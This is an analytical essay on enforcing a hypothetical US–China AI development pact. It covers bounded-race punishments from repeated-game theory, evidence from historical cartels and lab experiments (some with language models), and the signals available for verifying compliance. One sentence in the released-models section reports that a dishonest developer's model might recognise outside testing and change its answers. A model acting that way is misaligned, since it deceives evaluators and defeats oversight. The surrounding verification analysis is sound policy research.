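Everything above depends on whether a government would choose to race if its rival were racing. If it would, the agreement can threaten a race of any length without offering a later reward for carrying it out, but it may have no harsher punishment available. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI and share a risk of disaster, which appears when the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. A firm that races always does at least as well as it would if both raced, because its rival cannot go faster than full speed. So no equilibrium can hold a firm below its payoff from a permanent mutual race, however elaborate the punishments. When the risk is low enough, mutual racing is itself an equilibrium, and the worst one.

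In that case a bounded race would last several quarters, as in the third row of the table or those below it, and each side would find it unpleasant but wouldn't want to leave. The two governments could make a single quarter worse only by adding something to the race, such as wasteful spending or sabotage.

If the risk of catastrophe is high, a quarter of racing may already be harsh enough to deter cheating. Suppose a quarter of racing is worth 0 apart from some chance of a catastrophe that ends all payoffs for both sides. The future of the pact is worth 15.2 to each government, so a catastrophe risk of about 8.6% lowers the value of that quarter by 1.3, which is enough. But the pact would then be using the risk of catastrophe, which it is meant to prevent, as its penalty, and the alarm sounds about once every ten quarters of restraint even if nobody cheats. Over ten years, false alarms would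 expose the two governments to about a 27% chance of catastrophe, even though they would spend only 9% of the time racing.

Even at that level of risk, whether a government would rather sit the race out depends on how much its own restraint would reduce the danger. In the example, a side that holds back while the other races gets −1 for the quarter instead of 0. Holding back is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 6.6 percentage points (1 divided by 15.2). If one racer is half as dangerous as two, holding back lowers the chance by only 4.3 points, and both governments race without any carrot. If holding back removed the whole 8.6%, each would prefer to stop, and the threat of repeating the stick would have to keep them racing.

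Models of AI races differ on this point. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player who always develops safely avoids the risk of disaster but earns only 5.4 against an unsafe rival. Two unsafe players earn 68 each before allowing for the risk. If players can choose only between always safe and always unsafe development, mutual unsafe development is the only equilibrium when the risk is below about 51%. Between about 51% and 92%, mutual safety is also an equilibrium. Falling behind lowers a player's payoff so much that even a large risk doesn't make them switch to safe development against an unsafe rival.

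In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on whichever firm is ahead. A firm level with a racing rival can't reduce the danger by slowing down, so it may as well race. A firm with a lead can reduce it, and at high enough risk it prefers to slow down for a while even though its rival catches up. Permanent mutual racing then stops being an equilibrium. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries and finds that the leader would likewise rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout once a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. So the leader probably has the greater need of a reward for carrying out the punishment. If the United States is ahead, its threat to race may be less believable than its rival's.

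Fear of an all-out race may not stop a government from exceeding the limits by a small amount, and for such a government a bounded race would be a real punishment. But the penal code would then require both powers to race even though each thinks it reckless, and would treat a government's refusal as a breach. I doubt that any government would sign such a clause, or that its rival would believe the commitment if it did.

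Abreu's logic doesn't require the stick to be a race, however. Two governments could agree to shut down a large share of their commercial AI services for three months after an alarm. Both would lose money, and each would prefer to keep its own services running, so they would need a carrot to go through with the shutdown. But inspectors could check whether a data centre had shut down more easily than whether a laboratory was really working at full speed, and a false alarm would reduce revenue rather than safety. It is unclear whether the loss would be big enough to deter a serious attempt at dominance.

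### Limits on severity

Even if both sides are willing, they may not be able to make the punishment as harsh as they want. Billette de Villemeur, Flochel and Versaevel (2009), in *Optimal Collusion with Limited Severity Constraint*, study cartels with a cap on how much each firm can lose in a period. The cap might come from limited capacity, a regulation or investors who won't tolerate a bad year. If the cap is too high to matter, the firms gain nothing by punishing over several periods instead of one. If it does matter, a longer punishment lets less patient firms collude, and some finite length is always enough to get the full benefit. Unless firms are close to preferring to leave the market, they still have to be more patient than they would be without the cap, because they discount later losses when deciding whether to cheat today.

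The AI example is similar. With a perfect alarm and no floor on how bad a quarter of racing can be, the threat of punishment can deter cheating whenever δ is at least 0.5, provided that a side can always secure 0 by racing. If a quarter of racing were never worse than 0.3 for either side, even the threat of an endless race would deter cheating only if δ were at least about 0.59.

Quebec's government set a floor on retail petrol prices after a price war in which, according to the independent retailers' association, pump prices fell well below wholesale prices and some stations closed. A 2006 study by Gagné and others, cited by Billette de Villemeur and colleagues, found that price wars then became milder but lasted longer, and that the net effect on average margins was close to zero.

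An AI pact could easily have a floor of its own, because chips and electricity limit how fast either country can go, and neither can add much of them within a quarter. The governments might also agree to keep certain precautions in force during a race, such as securing the most capable models and testing them before use. That would make the race a weaker punishment. In the earlier table, if the precautions raised the value of a racing quarter from −0.28 to 0.40, the race would have to last six quarters instead of two. Above 0.69, no race would be long enough. I would still keep the precautions, because the extra quarters of racing would be safer.

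### When the same stick hurts one side more

The example so far treats the two governments as identical, but the United States and China are not. Suppose A loses twice as much as B from a quarter of racing, compared with restraint. To deter B, the harsh quarter still has to be worth about −1.3 to B, which makes it worth −3.6 to A. B's average value stays at 0.80 and A's falls to 0.60. The reward for returning to restraint also shrinks for A, which will take part in the harsh quarter only if sitting out would earn it less than 0.39. If A lost five times as much as B from racing, the pact would be worth nothing to A, even though A never cheats. A milder punishment, sized for A, would not deter B.

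Small differences may matter. In Gan's example with equal stakes, a pause can hold for about 19 months before monitoring becomes too expensive. If the leader expects to win 55% of the control at stake in a race instead of 50%, the pause can hold for only about 11 months, because the follower has less to gain from cooperating and more to gain from breaking out.

The symmetric stick isn't always the harshest punishment, even for identical players. *A note on Abreu (1986)* shows that if it leaves firms with more than the minimum their rivals could force on them, some asymmetric punishment is more severe. Abreu found the best asymmetric punishments much harder to describe. He also studied the best agreements that give identical firms unequal profits, and in some of them the firm that earns more at one point earns less later.

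The payoffs in the first section's table allow a simple version with two governments. Suppose the evidence identifies B as the cheat. B must then show restraint for one quarter while A races, so B gets −1 and A gets 2. B could gain 1 by racing too, since it would then get 0, but its punishment would start again and it would lose 1.9 in present value. So B accepts the punishment to get it over with. The same loss of 1.9 deters B from cheating in the first place, and A has no reason to call the punishment off. The example ignores any lead A would keep afterwards, which could be enough to make B refuse.

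Payments could achieve the same effect without giving anyone a head start. In *Collusion under monitoring of sales*, Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) study firms that can see one another's sales but not their prices, as in the cartels for vitamins and the feed additive lysine. They show that, in a class of such markets, symmetric punishments can't sustain any collusion, but firms can collude if those that sold more than their quota compensate those that sold less. Goldlücke and Kranz (2015) extend the idea to games whose conditions change over time, as they would in AI development. If the players can make voluntary payments to one another, stick-and-carrot punishments can support any outcome that an equilibrium based on public information could. Two unequal governments that were willing to pay each other might therefore not need an elaborate, lopsided race.

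## What cartels and laboratory players have done

Green and Porter predict that a working cartel will occasionally fight price wars even though nobody has cheated, and that high prices will return after each one. Most cartels hide what they do, so the prediction is hard to test. Statistical tests have relied mainly on one American railway cartel of the 1880s, which was legal and left weekly figures. Economic historians have also read the letters and minutes of a few other cartels, and experimenters have paid students to play simplified versions of the game.

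### The railway cartel

The Joint Executive Committee was a group of three to five railways that carried grain and other goods from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. It set official rates and allotted each member a share of the traffic. From January 1880 to April 1886, its grain rate averaged about 25 cents per hundred pounds and ranged from 12.5 to 40 cents.

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, tested whether changes in demand and costs alone could explain these swings, and concluded instead that the railways had switched between collusion and competition. He thought press reports of which weeks the members kept to the agreement were unreliable, so he inferred those weeks statistically from prices and traffic. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, repeated his analysis and also dated the price wars from an 1893 Senate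 report that shows when the cartel's rate departed from the recommended one.

| Source for the dates of the wars | Weeks of cooperation, out of 328 | How much higher the grain rate was in those weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Press reports | 203 (62%) | 36% |
| Porter's statistical method | 246 (75%) | 68% |
| Senate report | 251 (77%) | 52% |

The last column is calculated from Mariuzzo and Walsh's estimates and allows for the traffic that higher rates drove away. The gap is widest when the statistical method dates the price wars, because a method that sorts weeks partly by price will tend to find a large difference in price. The press reports avoid this problem, so their figure of 36% is more cautious, though it would be too low if they misdated the wars. Under all three ways of dating the wars, the cartel raised prices substantially and recovered from its wars several times.

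Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, tested the theory's claim about what starts a price war. He used a richer version of Porter's model, in which the chance of a war this week depends on whether there was one last week and shocks to demand can persist. A railway that secretly undercut the others should have gained a larger share of the traffic, so Ellison used four measures of unusual market shares as signs of cheating. According to Mariuzzo and Walsh, he found little evidence that any of these signs set off wars, but found that random shocks to demand did. His results gave some support to Green and Porter, and less to a rival theory in which wars break out during booms, when cheating is most profitable.

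Mariuzzo and Walsh reached a similar result from grain prices. Ships on the Great Lakes competed with the railways until ice closed the route each winter, so demand for rail transport rose and fell predictably. The railway cartel adjusted its rates to these seasons without fighting. Price wars followed when grain prices in New York differed from what traders had expected. If an AI pact behaved the same way, steady growth in computing power would threaten it less than an unforeseen jump in what a given amount of computing could do.

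Green and Porter's account needs shocks that hit every railway at once, because nobody could blame a particular member for them. But such shocks also fit a simpler story, in which a fragile cartel collapsed whenever business went badly and the members repaired it afterwards. The cartel's own commissioner, Albert Fink, called it a "house of cards". The railways carried heavy debts, and some of them did cheat. A new line, the Chicago and Atlantic, entered in mid-1883. According to the press, the members cooperated in 162 of the 208 weeks from 1880 to 1883 but in only 34 of the 104 weeks of 1884 and 1885. Entry probably explains only part of this drop, but it is a warning for a pact between two powers if a third could catch up with them.

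Prices are high, then low, then high again under both explanations, so telling the two apart requires knowing what the firms thought they were doing.

### Six price wars over bromine

*Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?* (Levenstein 1996) examines the bromine cartel, whose members' letters survive. From 1885 to 1914, American and German producers divided up the world market and kept prices high. Their agreement held about 80% of the time, interrupted by six price wars. Levenstein separated wars that began because firms could not tell whether others were complying ("monitoring" in the table) from those in which a firm openly broke the agreement to get better terms ("bargaining"). Dow is the Michigan chemical company, which joined the industry in the 1890s with a cheaper process.

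| War | What set it off | Weeks | Total fall in price | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1886–87 | German firms undercut the Americans to drive them out of Europe | 22 | 6% | Bargaining |
| 1888 | German firms believed that Americans were exporting to Europe | 12 | 4% | Monitoring |
| 1891–92 | The cartel's contracts expired and the members disputed new terms | 82 | 39% | Bargaining |
| 1902 | Dow signed with distributors outside the cartel | 6 | 43% | Monitoring |
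| 1903 | Dow tried to raise the price and the cartel's distributors refused | 21 | 0% | Bargaining |
| 1905–08 | German firms retaliated against Dow's sales in Europe | 201 | 57% | Bargaining |

The price wars of 1888 and 1902 look like the false alarms the theory describes. In both cases the accused side seems not to have meant to break any agreement, and cooperation resumed within three months. Levenstein calls such wars short and mild. The 1902 war was short but not mild, since the price fell 43% in six weeks, though it stayed above her estimate of the competitive level. Neither war ran for a term fixed in advance. Each ended when the firms exchanged letters assuring one another that they would stop undercutting.

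These two wars account for only 18 of the 344 weeks of fighting. The rest was over terms. In 1905 the German producers offered bromides in New York at half the going price, hoping to push Dow out of Europe. Dow stopped selling at home, stockpiled its output and sold more in Germany. The war lasted almost four years and ended only after Dow's representatives had crossed the Atlantic three times. Dow got better terms than before. Herbert Dow wrote that, under the Germans' rule for such fights, a firm that won a certain share of the market during a war was entitled to keep that share in the truce.

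That rule would be dangerous in an AI pact. If the two governments based new ceilings on how well each side had done in the last bounded race, both would have a reason to race harder than the punishment required, and a side that expected to do well might welcome an alarm. Returning to exactly the old limits would remove that incentive, at least in theory.

The threat of a price war helped the cartel more than actual price wars did. In 1896 Dow's predecessor company wanted to leave the cartel, which limited it to 200,000 pounds of bromine a year when it could make more than 350,000. The cartel's distributors claimed to have 800,000 pounds in storage and threatened to dump it on the market. When the company demanded proof, the cartel's agent showed its representative the books. The company's treasurer predicted that they would come out of a fight "with feathers gone, minus a leg, wings broken",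 and the company signed for another five years at 200,000 pounds. A government could similarly make the threat of a race believable by letting its rival inspect computing capacity that it was holding idle.

With experience, the producers stopped relying on price wars. In 1908 Dow and the Germans signed an agreement that threatened price cuts for violations, but they never carried out the threat. When bromides turned up on the wrong continent, chemists analysed them to find out who had made them, and the guilty firm paid the other. This system of fines, discussed earlier, depended on investigations that the firms paid for. By then they also had fewer parties to watch, and price wars had disrupted their long-term contracts and left customers unsure of future prices.

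The agreement lasted until the First World War. On 3 August 1914, as war spread, Herbert Dow wrote to two British firms to offer them bromides. The Germans could no longer punish him, and nobody knew when they would be able to again. In the terms of the earlier sections, δ had fallen too far to sustain cooperation.

Other industries of the period had few price wars of the Green and Porter kind. In Levenstein's survey, the closest match is International Paper, a firm formed by merger, which cut its price sharply in 1905 after its sales fell and soon raised it again. In wire nails and newsprint, new firms with large debts kept secretly undercutting one another, and the threat of future punishment could not stop them. Their price wars were the longest and deepest, and many of these industries ended them only by merging.

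### Milder answers in sugar, and a war over oil

American sugar refiners ran a trade association, the Sugar Institute, from the late 1920s until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1936. Genesove and Mullin (2001), in *Rules, Communication, and Collusion*, studied notes of its weekly meetings. The refiners agreed on uniform business practices, which made any price cut easy to see, but did not fix prices or output. They used the meetings to decide whether a suspicious move was cheating. Some refiners cheated, contrary to the theory. The others retaliated in a limited way, often by matching the particular concession, and kept the rest of the agreement going.

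Matching a breach is the opposite of the arrangement that Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti found best for a cartel, in which the response is either nothing or the worst available. Matching deters less, because the cheat keeps what it gained before the others caught up. But it limits the damage from a false accusation, and it suits small breaches. Under an AI pact, if one side trained a model 10% over the limit, the other might be allowed the same overrun for three months. Two governments could use that response for small overruns and a full bounded race for larger ones.

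Unlike the cartels discussed so far, which consisted of companies, OPEC+ is a group of oil-exporting states that includes Saudi Arabia and Russia. Its members fought a short price war in the spring of 2020. Demand was falling as the pandemic spread, and on 6 March Russia refused to join a further cut in output. Within days Saudi Arabia cut its prices sharply and announced that it would pump far more oil, and on 9 March the price of crude fell by about a quarter. On 12 April the group agreed to cut output by 9.7 million barrels a day from May, the largest cut it had ever made.

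The war lasted about five weeks, hurt both sides and led to closer cooperation than before, which roughly matches Abreu's stick and carrot. But the war didn't follow an ambiguous signal, because Russia had refused in public, and the exporters hadn't agreed how long it would last. They were arguing over how to share the burden of a collapse in demand, so in Levenstein's terms this was a bargaining war. It's also hard to say how much the war did to bring Russia back, because the collapse had given every exporter reason to want a deal by April, and the American president was pressing for one. The truce didn't undo the damage at once. Storage tanks were filling up, and on 20 April, eight days after the deal, the price of a leading American oil contract fell below zero.

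### Students playing for money

Experimenters, unlike historians, can control what players know and how long they expect the game to last. The usual game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma that ends after each round with a fixed probability, so the chance of another round acts as the discount factor.

Rojas, in *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, built Green and Porter's assumptions into such a game. Two players, acting as firms, each chose a low or high output. Demand had a 60% chance of being medium and a 20% chance each of being high or low. In one version the players knew neither the state of demand nor each other's choice, so a bad result could mean weak demand or a cheating rival. In another they knew demand in advance and saw the rival's choices. In a third they saw the rival's choices but could not foresee demand. Seeing the rival's choices was critical for collusion,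 but knowing demand did not help it and sometimes hurt it.

Rojas found some support for Green and Porter's theory, but permanent price wars described the players' behaviour better than temporary ones. This counts against the idea that people fall naturally into a punishment of limited length. The theory allows permanent wars too, so the result doesn't refute it. A long temporary war is also hard to tell from a permanent one when the game may end first.

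Aoyagi and Fréchette, whose experiment Rojas summarises, varied how noisy the shared signal was. Players earned less as the noise increased, in line with the earlier calculations for an AI alarm. They chose whether to cooperate or punish based only on whether the latest signal passed a threshold. This kind of punishment has no fixed length, since one good signal ends it, and nobody has to remember when it began.

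In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber added mistakes to the game. Their 384 participants played games that had a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round. In most versions, the computer reversed one in eight of the players' chosen moves. Each player saw the other's actual move but not the intended one. When the payoffs made cooperation sustainable, the players who did best were lenient, meaning they did not retaliate after a single defection. Many of them were also forgiving, meaning they tried to return to cooperation after punishing.

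Leniency here works like the rule that starts a race only after two bad readings. That rule needed a very long race to deter cheating. Laboratory players could wait before punishing because a mistake did them little harm and another round followed within moments. A government watching for a breakout may feel it cannot ignore the first warning.

Talking changes behaviour more than any of this. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, let players exchange messages either before a game or before every round. They also worked out short punishments that would survive renegotiation in their game. With accurate signals, it is enough for the cheat to cooperate for one round while the other player defects, and then both return to cooperation. The punisher gains from that round, so has no reason to call it off. With noisy public signals, one round is not enough, because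 the punished player is tempted to defect again and hope that the signal does not reveal it. Adding a second round in which both defect removes that temptation.

Anwar and Georgalos (2026) report in *Playing Against the Machine* that talking before the game raised cooperation in Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment by 53 percentage points when monitoring was good. When players could talk before every round, between 94% and 100% of them used lenient and forgiving strategies. Anwar and Georgalos's own experiment had 234 participants, most of whom played against GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI. One conversation before the game raised cooperation from 49% to 84%. Talking before every round added less than one percentage point.

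Their most useful result for a bounded race is that participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but when the other player defected, they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. In this game a player who defected gained 7 points at once and lost 13 in each later round of mutual defection. The game continued after each round with a probability of 0.8, so a defector who was certain to be punished for one round would lose an expected 10.4 points, more than the gain. If the punishment came only half the time, the expected loss would be 5.2 points, less than the gain, so the punishment would have to last two rounds to deter defection. In the quarterly AI example with a perfect alarm, if the injured side started the race only half the time, the race would have to last three quarters instead of two.

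### Algorithms and language models

Pricing software has produced the clearest temporary punishments. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simple programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs learned through Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how well each action has worked in each situation. Nobody had told them to collude, and they could not communicate, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both then raised their prices over several periods to roughly the earlier level.

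Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, in a 2026 study that Anwar and Georgalos describe, compared Q-learning programs with people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When the programs played the same partner throughout, they rarely used a grim trigger. One of their main strategies was win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. If two such players are cooperating and one defects, the victim does badly and switches to defection, while the defector does well and keeps defecting. Both then do badly, so they return to cooperation after exactly one round of mutual defection, which is the shortest possible bounded race. Human players hardly ever use this strategy, and in the quarterly AI example a single quarter of racing was not quite enough to deter cheating.

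Language models behave differently from both cartels and human players, and the findings vary with the model. In an earlier version of the same study, two copies of GPT-3.5 cooperated readily, but their behaviour hardly changed when the game was likely to last longer or the rewards for cooperating were higher. Akata and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 tended not to forgive a single defection and ignored the chance that the game would go on. Both models are now several generations old. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, the newer GPT-5.2 was best described by tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move. It rarely defected first, but once a human had defected, it punished for longer than humans did.

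A player using tit-for-tat stops punishing as soon as the other side cooperates. But when both players use it, one mistaken defection makes them take turns punishing each other until another mistake happens to break the cycle. An agreed end date prevents this, because both sides stop on the same day.

### From firms and students to governments

Short punishments followed by cooperation occur in both cartels and laboratories. But the cartel cases contain no evidence that members agreed beforehand how long a war would last and then kept to that term. Firms ended wars by talking or by striking a new bargain, so the fixed end that defines a bounded race is its feature with the least historical support.

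The evidence on recovery probably also makes the method look more effective than it is. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, surveyed many empirical studies and concluded that plenty of cartels survive. But a cartel that collapsed in its first price war is less likely to leave decades of weekly figures or letters for an economist to study. Firms in industries that failed to recover often merged, which two governments can't do. The bromine producers are a better comparison here than the railways, because they competed across a national border, several of the German firms belonged to state governments, and they could not merge. They reached a stable agreement after the longest price war in the industry's history.

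Firms and laboratory players also had far more practice than two governments would get. The railways set rates every week and went through several price wars in six years, and the laboratory players played many games in an hour or two. The United States and China might face one serious alarm in a decade, with different leaders in office each time, so they would have little chance to learn that races end when they are supposed to. The closest precedent between nuclear powers, the moratorium on nuclear tests that began in 1958, broke down only once, so it gave them little practice either.

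The stakes also differ, since the students risked only a few points by carrying out a threat. A government that had to race at some risk to its own population might hesitate more, or its own hawks might make it less able to hold back. The percentages from these experiments are therefore a poor guide to what governments would do. There is stronger evidence for the value of talking before anyone retaliates, because it appears in the bromine letters, the sugar refiners' meetings and the experiments. An AI pact would lose little by requiring a few days of consultation between an alarm and a race, provided that neither side could use the delay to extend its lead.

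## What could count as evidence of cheating in an AI agreement

Secret overproduction in a cartel lowers the market price, which all members can see. AI development has no equivalent measure. A government could break a limit by training more than it declares at a known data centre or by secretly building another one, and evidence that would reveal one kind of cheating may not reveal the other.

For each possible signal, the two governments would want to know how cheating would affect it, which innocent events could look the same, which kinds of cheating it would miss, and the detection lag (the time between the start of the cheating and the other side learning of it). Verification researchers have estimated how big a hidden site must be for satellites to find it, but there seems to be no published false-alarm rate for any of the signals below, so nobody knows the value of *p* in the earlier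 sections.

### Counting chips

Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, and few factories can make them. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones. A government building a secret data centre would have to divert chips, so its cheating would appear as a gap between the number produced and the number accounted for.

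Many AI chips are already unaccounted for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from figures by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch could name the company that owned 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and left 3.36 million with a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unexplained. Many of those probably belong to firms with nothing to hide. If any unexplained chip were enough to trigger a race, one would begin as soon as the pact took effect.

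If governments counted all chips at the start and then tracked every new one from the factory, later gaps would be stronger evidence of cheating. But chips diverted before the first count would remain unaccounted for, and governments would discover new gaps only at the next count. They also couldn't rely on each other's declarations of how they used their chips because, as the UN notes, self-reporting doesn't replace outside oversight.

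### Power use and satellite images

Large data centres need a lot of electricity and cooling, which outsiders can often see. For Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, analysts used satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and regulatory filings to estimate that the site had 237 megawatts (MW) of power for computing and the equivalent of 199,000 H100s (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of AI computing power). They could only speculate about which part of Google used the site. Satellite images also can't show whether chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so they are little help in detecting cheating at a known site.

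They are more useful for finding unknown data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a classifier built by Joshua Clymer in 2025 recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. This is a single study using public data, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Whether a 10 MW cut-off is good enough depends on the limit set for a training run. Proposed limits range from 10²⁴ operations, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, to 10²⁷ in two other proposals. The last two columns of the table are illustrative calculations that assume each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its peak.

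| Size of site (H100s) | Power | What the cooling looks like | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10 months | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside an unusually small building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | A very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 10 months |

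Satellites could help enforce the looser limit, because a site small enough to escape detection would need longer to break it than any pact is likely to last. They couldn't enforce the stricter limit, because 1,000 chips in a building that looks like a hotel would break it in a month.

Electricity records can cause false alarms because smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines draw a high, steady load day and night, as data centres do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. Suppose that the search turned up 1,000 innocent sites resembling a covert AI project. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 10% a quarter, the governments would have to misjudge each site no more than about once in 9,500 quarters.

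A determined cheat would also hide its data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), some of the methods for spotting underground construction can't tell a data centre from other digging, and reactors like those on warships could power one off the grid. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that the seabed could hold 100,000 H100s, though only under demanding conditions. Satellites can spot a new data centre being built before any training starts, but they may give no early warning if a factory is converted instead.

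### Inspections and reports from the hardware

Inspectors can check the chips at a declared site directly. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose attaching a secure processor to each AI chip that could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing. An international body would keep a registry of these devices, inspect them at random and ask for an explanation whenever the logs showed that a device had been switched off. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* relies mainly on network taps, which record the traffic between chips. The operator commits to its records before learning which ones inspectors will pick, and the inspectors check the sample in a room with no outside connection.

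Random sampling can catch large-scale tampering with few tests. In Aarne and Petrie's example, inspectors test one finished device in every thousand. If a government has compromised 1,000 devices, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one. By the same formula, the chance is 95% for 3,000 devices and under 10% for 100. But inspectors would be just as likely to find an accidental fault, such as a seal broken by careless shipping, if it affected as many devices. How much a find counts as evidence of cheating therefore depends on whether they can tell an accident from tampering when they examine the device.

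*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes another source of false alarms. One way to check a declared computation is to run it again, but AI chips don't always produce identical results from identical inputs, so an honest operator could fail the test unless engineers control for the variation. Methods that rely on samples and approximations may also fail to distinguish a small violation from noise. Baker and colleagues think that cheats will probably be able to get round the chip-based methods until researchers make substantial progress on them. When these methods work, the detection lag could be as short as the interval between checks, which is shorter than for any other signal, but they reveal nothing about unregistered sites.

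### Whistleblowers, spies and released models

The people working on a covert project can provide evidence of it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that intelligence agencies would watch for AI researchers who suddenly change their behaviour and for companies that might be fronts. Both can have innocent explanations. For example, a researcher who stops publishing may have joined a classified project that the pact allows. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but of unclear effectiveness, because their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A small, carefully chosen team might never produce a whistleblower, while a large one might produce one within weeks, so there is no meaningful average delay between a violation and a report.

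The capabilities of released models seem to be the closest equivalent to a market price, because anybody can test them. If a country's new model is far better than its declared computing power should allow, the country may have cheated, or it may have found a better algorithm or better data. Those improvements would be legal under a pact that limited only computing power. Testing also misses any model that a cheating country keeps to itself, such as one used for AI research or cyberattacks. Since such a country has good reason to hold back its best model, a surprisingly good release could even be more likely to come from an honest government than a dishonest one. Baker and colleagues add that a dishonest developer might recognise when outsiders were testing its model and change the answers. The lag would also be long, because the evidence arrives only after training has finished.

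### How long a covert project could stay hidden

The most specific estimates come from the AI Futures Project, whose plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040 depends on the United States and China not cheating successfully. A commenter in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate, with 80% confidence, that if China prepared competently for a year before the deal, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant computing power without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence of violation". The median is 1.5 million H100s, because the world's stock would have grown well beyond today's by the time the deal begins. On the same assumption as in the table, 1.5 million H100s working as one could reach 10²⁷ operations in under three weeks, though a cheat would probably have to spread them over several sites and would lose efficiency.

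That figure does not allow for later detection. One of the group's members estimated a chance of around 10% that such a project would reach AI able to outdo top human experts before 2040 without being detected, assuming that the plan's monitoring was in place. The same person put the chance that the deal itself would collapse or badly degrade in that time at about 50%. These are modellers' judgements about a hypothetical situation, and the group says in the same post that it remains substantially uncertain about covert projects.

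An estimate of how long a project could hide gives a value for *q* in the alarm model. If a covert site stays hidden for two years on average, and the chance of finding it is the same every quarter, then *q* is about one in eight. With the temptation *k* still set to 1, deterrence would require false alarms to come less often than once every sixteen quarters.

### Evidence that both sides can see

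It also matters who holds the evidence. A public signal is evidence that both governments see and that each knows the other has seen, such as an inspector's report delivered to both on the same day. Private intelligence is evidence that only one government has, and that government may be unable to show it without exposing an agent or an intercepted channel. The accused government will deny cheating whether or not it is guilty. Baker and colleagues list the difficulty of checking such claims as a main drawback of relying on national intelligence.

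Even excellent private evidence may not deter cheating, because a side that expects compliance attributes a bad signal to error. Wolitzky's two-period example showed this, and *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* (Jehiel and Samuelson, 2023) makes the same point about a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the first section. If the errors are independent, the simple threat to stop cooperating after a bad signal never works.

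Economists have found ways to explain why a player would act on a bad signal, and one fits rival governments fairly well. If each player starts with real doubt about whether the other ever meant to cooperate, a bad signal increases that doubt, and the player acts on it. Washington and Beijing would have such doubts about each other. But if one government responds by racing, the government it suspects may not know why.

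Suppose the punishment for cheating is a race lasting three quarters, and a secret source persuades A that B has cheated. A starts racing. B is innocent, or at least sees no public alarm, so it treats A's race as a breach and begins its own three-quarter punishment one quarter later. When A's term ends, A returns to restraint but finds B still racing, which A sees as a new breach.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
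|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | races | races | races | restrains | races | races | races | restrains |
| B | restrains | races | races | races | restrains | races | races | races |

Each side follows the agreed rule exactly, but they never again show restraint in the same quarter. With the payoffs from the first section, each averages 0.25 a quarter, compared with 0.79 when the same three-quarter race follows a public alarm that fires falsely 10% of the time. A punishment phase with a fixed end works only if both sides start counting on the same day.

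An inspection can turn a private signal into a public one. Aarne and Petrie point out that intelligence agencies have identified undeclared nuclear sites for the International Atomic Energy Agency to investigate. In an AI pact, A could similarly give a joint inspection body a location without revealing how it found the site. The body would demand access within a fixed time, and only the result of the inspection could start a race. If B refused access, the refusal would be public and indisputable, and Baker and colleagues suggest defining it as a violation in its own right.

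If A names a site for inspection, B may learn which of its secrets has leaked, and could move the chips before the inspectors arrive. A could also use invented tips to request inspections of sensitive military buildings, so the pact would probably need a yearly limit on requests.

### Which alarms would be good enough

With *k* = 1, a signal passes the alarm model's test if cheating more than doubles the chance of an alarm. Released models probably fail this test. Unexplained chips, power loads and satellite images also seem too ambiguous to justify a race on their own, although a chip register that began with a thorough census could do much better. The most promising triggers are a failed inspection, confirmed by a second check to rule out accidents, and a refusal to admit inspectors by the deadline. An honest government would rarely do either, but a cheating government whose site had come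 under suspicion would find it hard to avoid doing one or the other.

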